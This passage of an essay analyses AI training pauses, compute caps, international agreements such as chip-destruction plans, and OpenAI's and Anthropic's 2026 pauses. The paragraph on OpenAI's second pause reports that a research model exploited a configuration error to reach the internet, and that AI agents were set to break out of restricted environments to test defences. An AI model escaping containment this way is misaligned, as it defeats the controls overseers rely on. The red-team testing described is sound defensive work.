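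That depends on companies keeping to the thresholds. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, and it doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. A company could stay just within an agreed limit and keep improving its model's reasoning without breaking a rule. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

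### Agreements that reach chips and ideas

Larsen and Dean expect their 15% cap to delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is probably not enough. They want governments to use that year to set up a more durable agreement, such as Plan A from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* or Plan S from MIRI. A restraint can therefore also end when a stricter one replaces it, in which case nobody uses the overhang. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate such an agreement, and resume as slowly as competition allowed if the talks failed.

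International agreements could last for years or decades, which makes their endings more dangerous. In its August proposals, the AI Futures Project calls the unused computing power "dry tinder" that could fuel a very fast takeoff if an agreement collapsed. Plan A therefore includes what the group calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which the countries' chips are meant to be destroyed if the agreement ends.

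Destroying chips could greatly limit the jump in computing power used for capabilities when an agreement fails. Suppose the agreement let companies use 15% of their computing power for capabilities, and 90% of all chips are destroyed soon after it fails. A company that puts 64% of the remaining tenth into capabilities would be using 6.4% of its old total, less than half of what it used under the agreement. If the agreement had instead capped run size for four years, destroying 90% of the chips would cut a gap of about 116-fold to about 12-fold.

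The obvious difficulty is that each side would want to save its own chips. The AI Futures Project also worries about "dark compute", meaning chips that an agreement doesn't cover. A country hiding 2% of the world's chips is a minor problem while everyone else has the other 98%. If everyone else is down to a tenth of what they had, the hidden stock becomes a fifth as large as theirs.

Plan A would make all AI research public, which should discourage companies from funding capabilities research, since competitors would share the benefit. Any methods that still accumulated would be available to everyone when the agreement ended, so the algorithmic overhang would be smaller but far more widely shared.

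MIRI's proposal goes further by restricting algorithm research as well as chips. Suppose algorithms would otherwise have improved threefold a year, and the ban eliminated 90% of that progress, measured in orders of magnitude. After ten years, algorithms would have improved only threefold, as much as in one year without the ban, and even that gain would be hard to exploit without spare chips. If the ban stopped only half of the progress, the improvement would be about 240-fold.

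### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, and its accounts show on a small scale how a pause ends. The first pause followed the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company first barred its frontier models from any job in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune.

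OpenAI did not restart its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September the company was still holding back some small experimental runs. The slow period ended gradually, mostly because engineers had to rebuild the environment that each job ran in, starting with safety work.

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, six days after the large run restarted, but the restarted run was for later versions, so the release was not a fast rebound. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from a training run on more than 100,000 chips, OpenAI's largest so far. The pause had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It also had a lasting effect, because new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs, so the same chips get through about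 a sixth less of that work. At the industry's rate of growth, new capacity makes up for this in less than two months.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident of its extra safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed. To test its defences, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, eleven days after they stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of this on 23 October, according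 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, just under seven weeks after training resumed. Nobody outside the company can say how much sooner the models would have appeared without the pause. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that they had paused without knowing whether rival companies followed similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

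Anthropic then announced its own delay, putting off pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then (UNN, *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, 2026). It is moving more than a hundred employees to safety, security and related work. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some, but not all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the real one, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough.

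| Restraint | What stopped | Length | Growth in capacity meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its newest models for release | 2 weeks | 5% |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | About 5½ weeks, if it began when OpenAI disclosed the breach | 13% |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | 4% |
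| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | 15% |

The last column applies the seven-month doubling time to each period. Even the longest pause would leave a company with only 15% more computing power than when it stopped, a trivial overhang compared with the factors of 4 to 35 in the earlier table. Two weeks is too short for a chipmaker to cancel an order, for researchers to change careers or for investors to lose interest, so the pauses can't test the argument that demand would fall.

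These pauses also provide little evidence about catch-up speed. Models come out weeks or months apart, so an eleven-day delay is hard to distinguish from ordinary release delays. Both companies also kept some research going, so they had work ready when the large runs resumed. A company that had stopped large runs for four years would have more ideas waiting to be tested, but no recent experience with full-size runs.

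Lifland's modelling suggests that most of the time lost to a short delay is recovered. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week wait will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the true delay is a little longer. If so, the company recovers about 95% of the time it gave up. That percentage does not apply to a long pause, because Anthropic is delaying one stage of work while its researchers continue the rest, whereas a cap lasting years would eventually hold up everything that depends on large runs.

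Employees at both companies have discussed a different kind of restraint. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, says that the options include stopping the training of more advanced models and keeping future frontier models inside the laboratories. By 24 November, neither company had adopted either option for its whole next generation. Keeping models in-house would slow public releases but not research, so the deployment overhang would grow as fast as the frontier advanced. If a company later released its best model, or a rival released an equal one, the public would get several generations of progress in a day.
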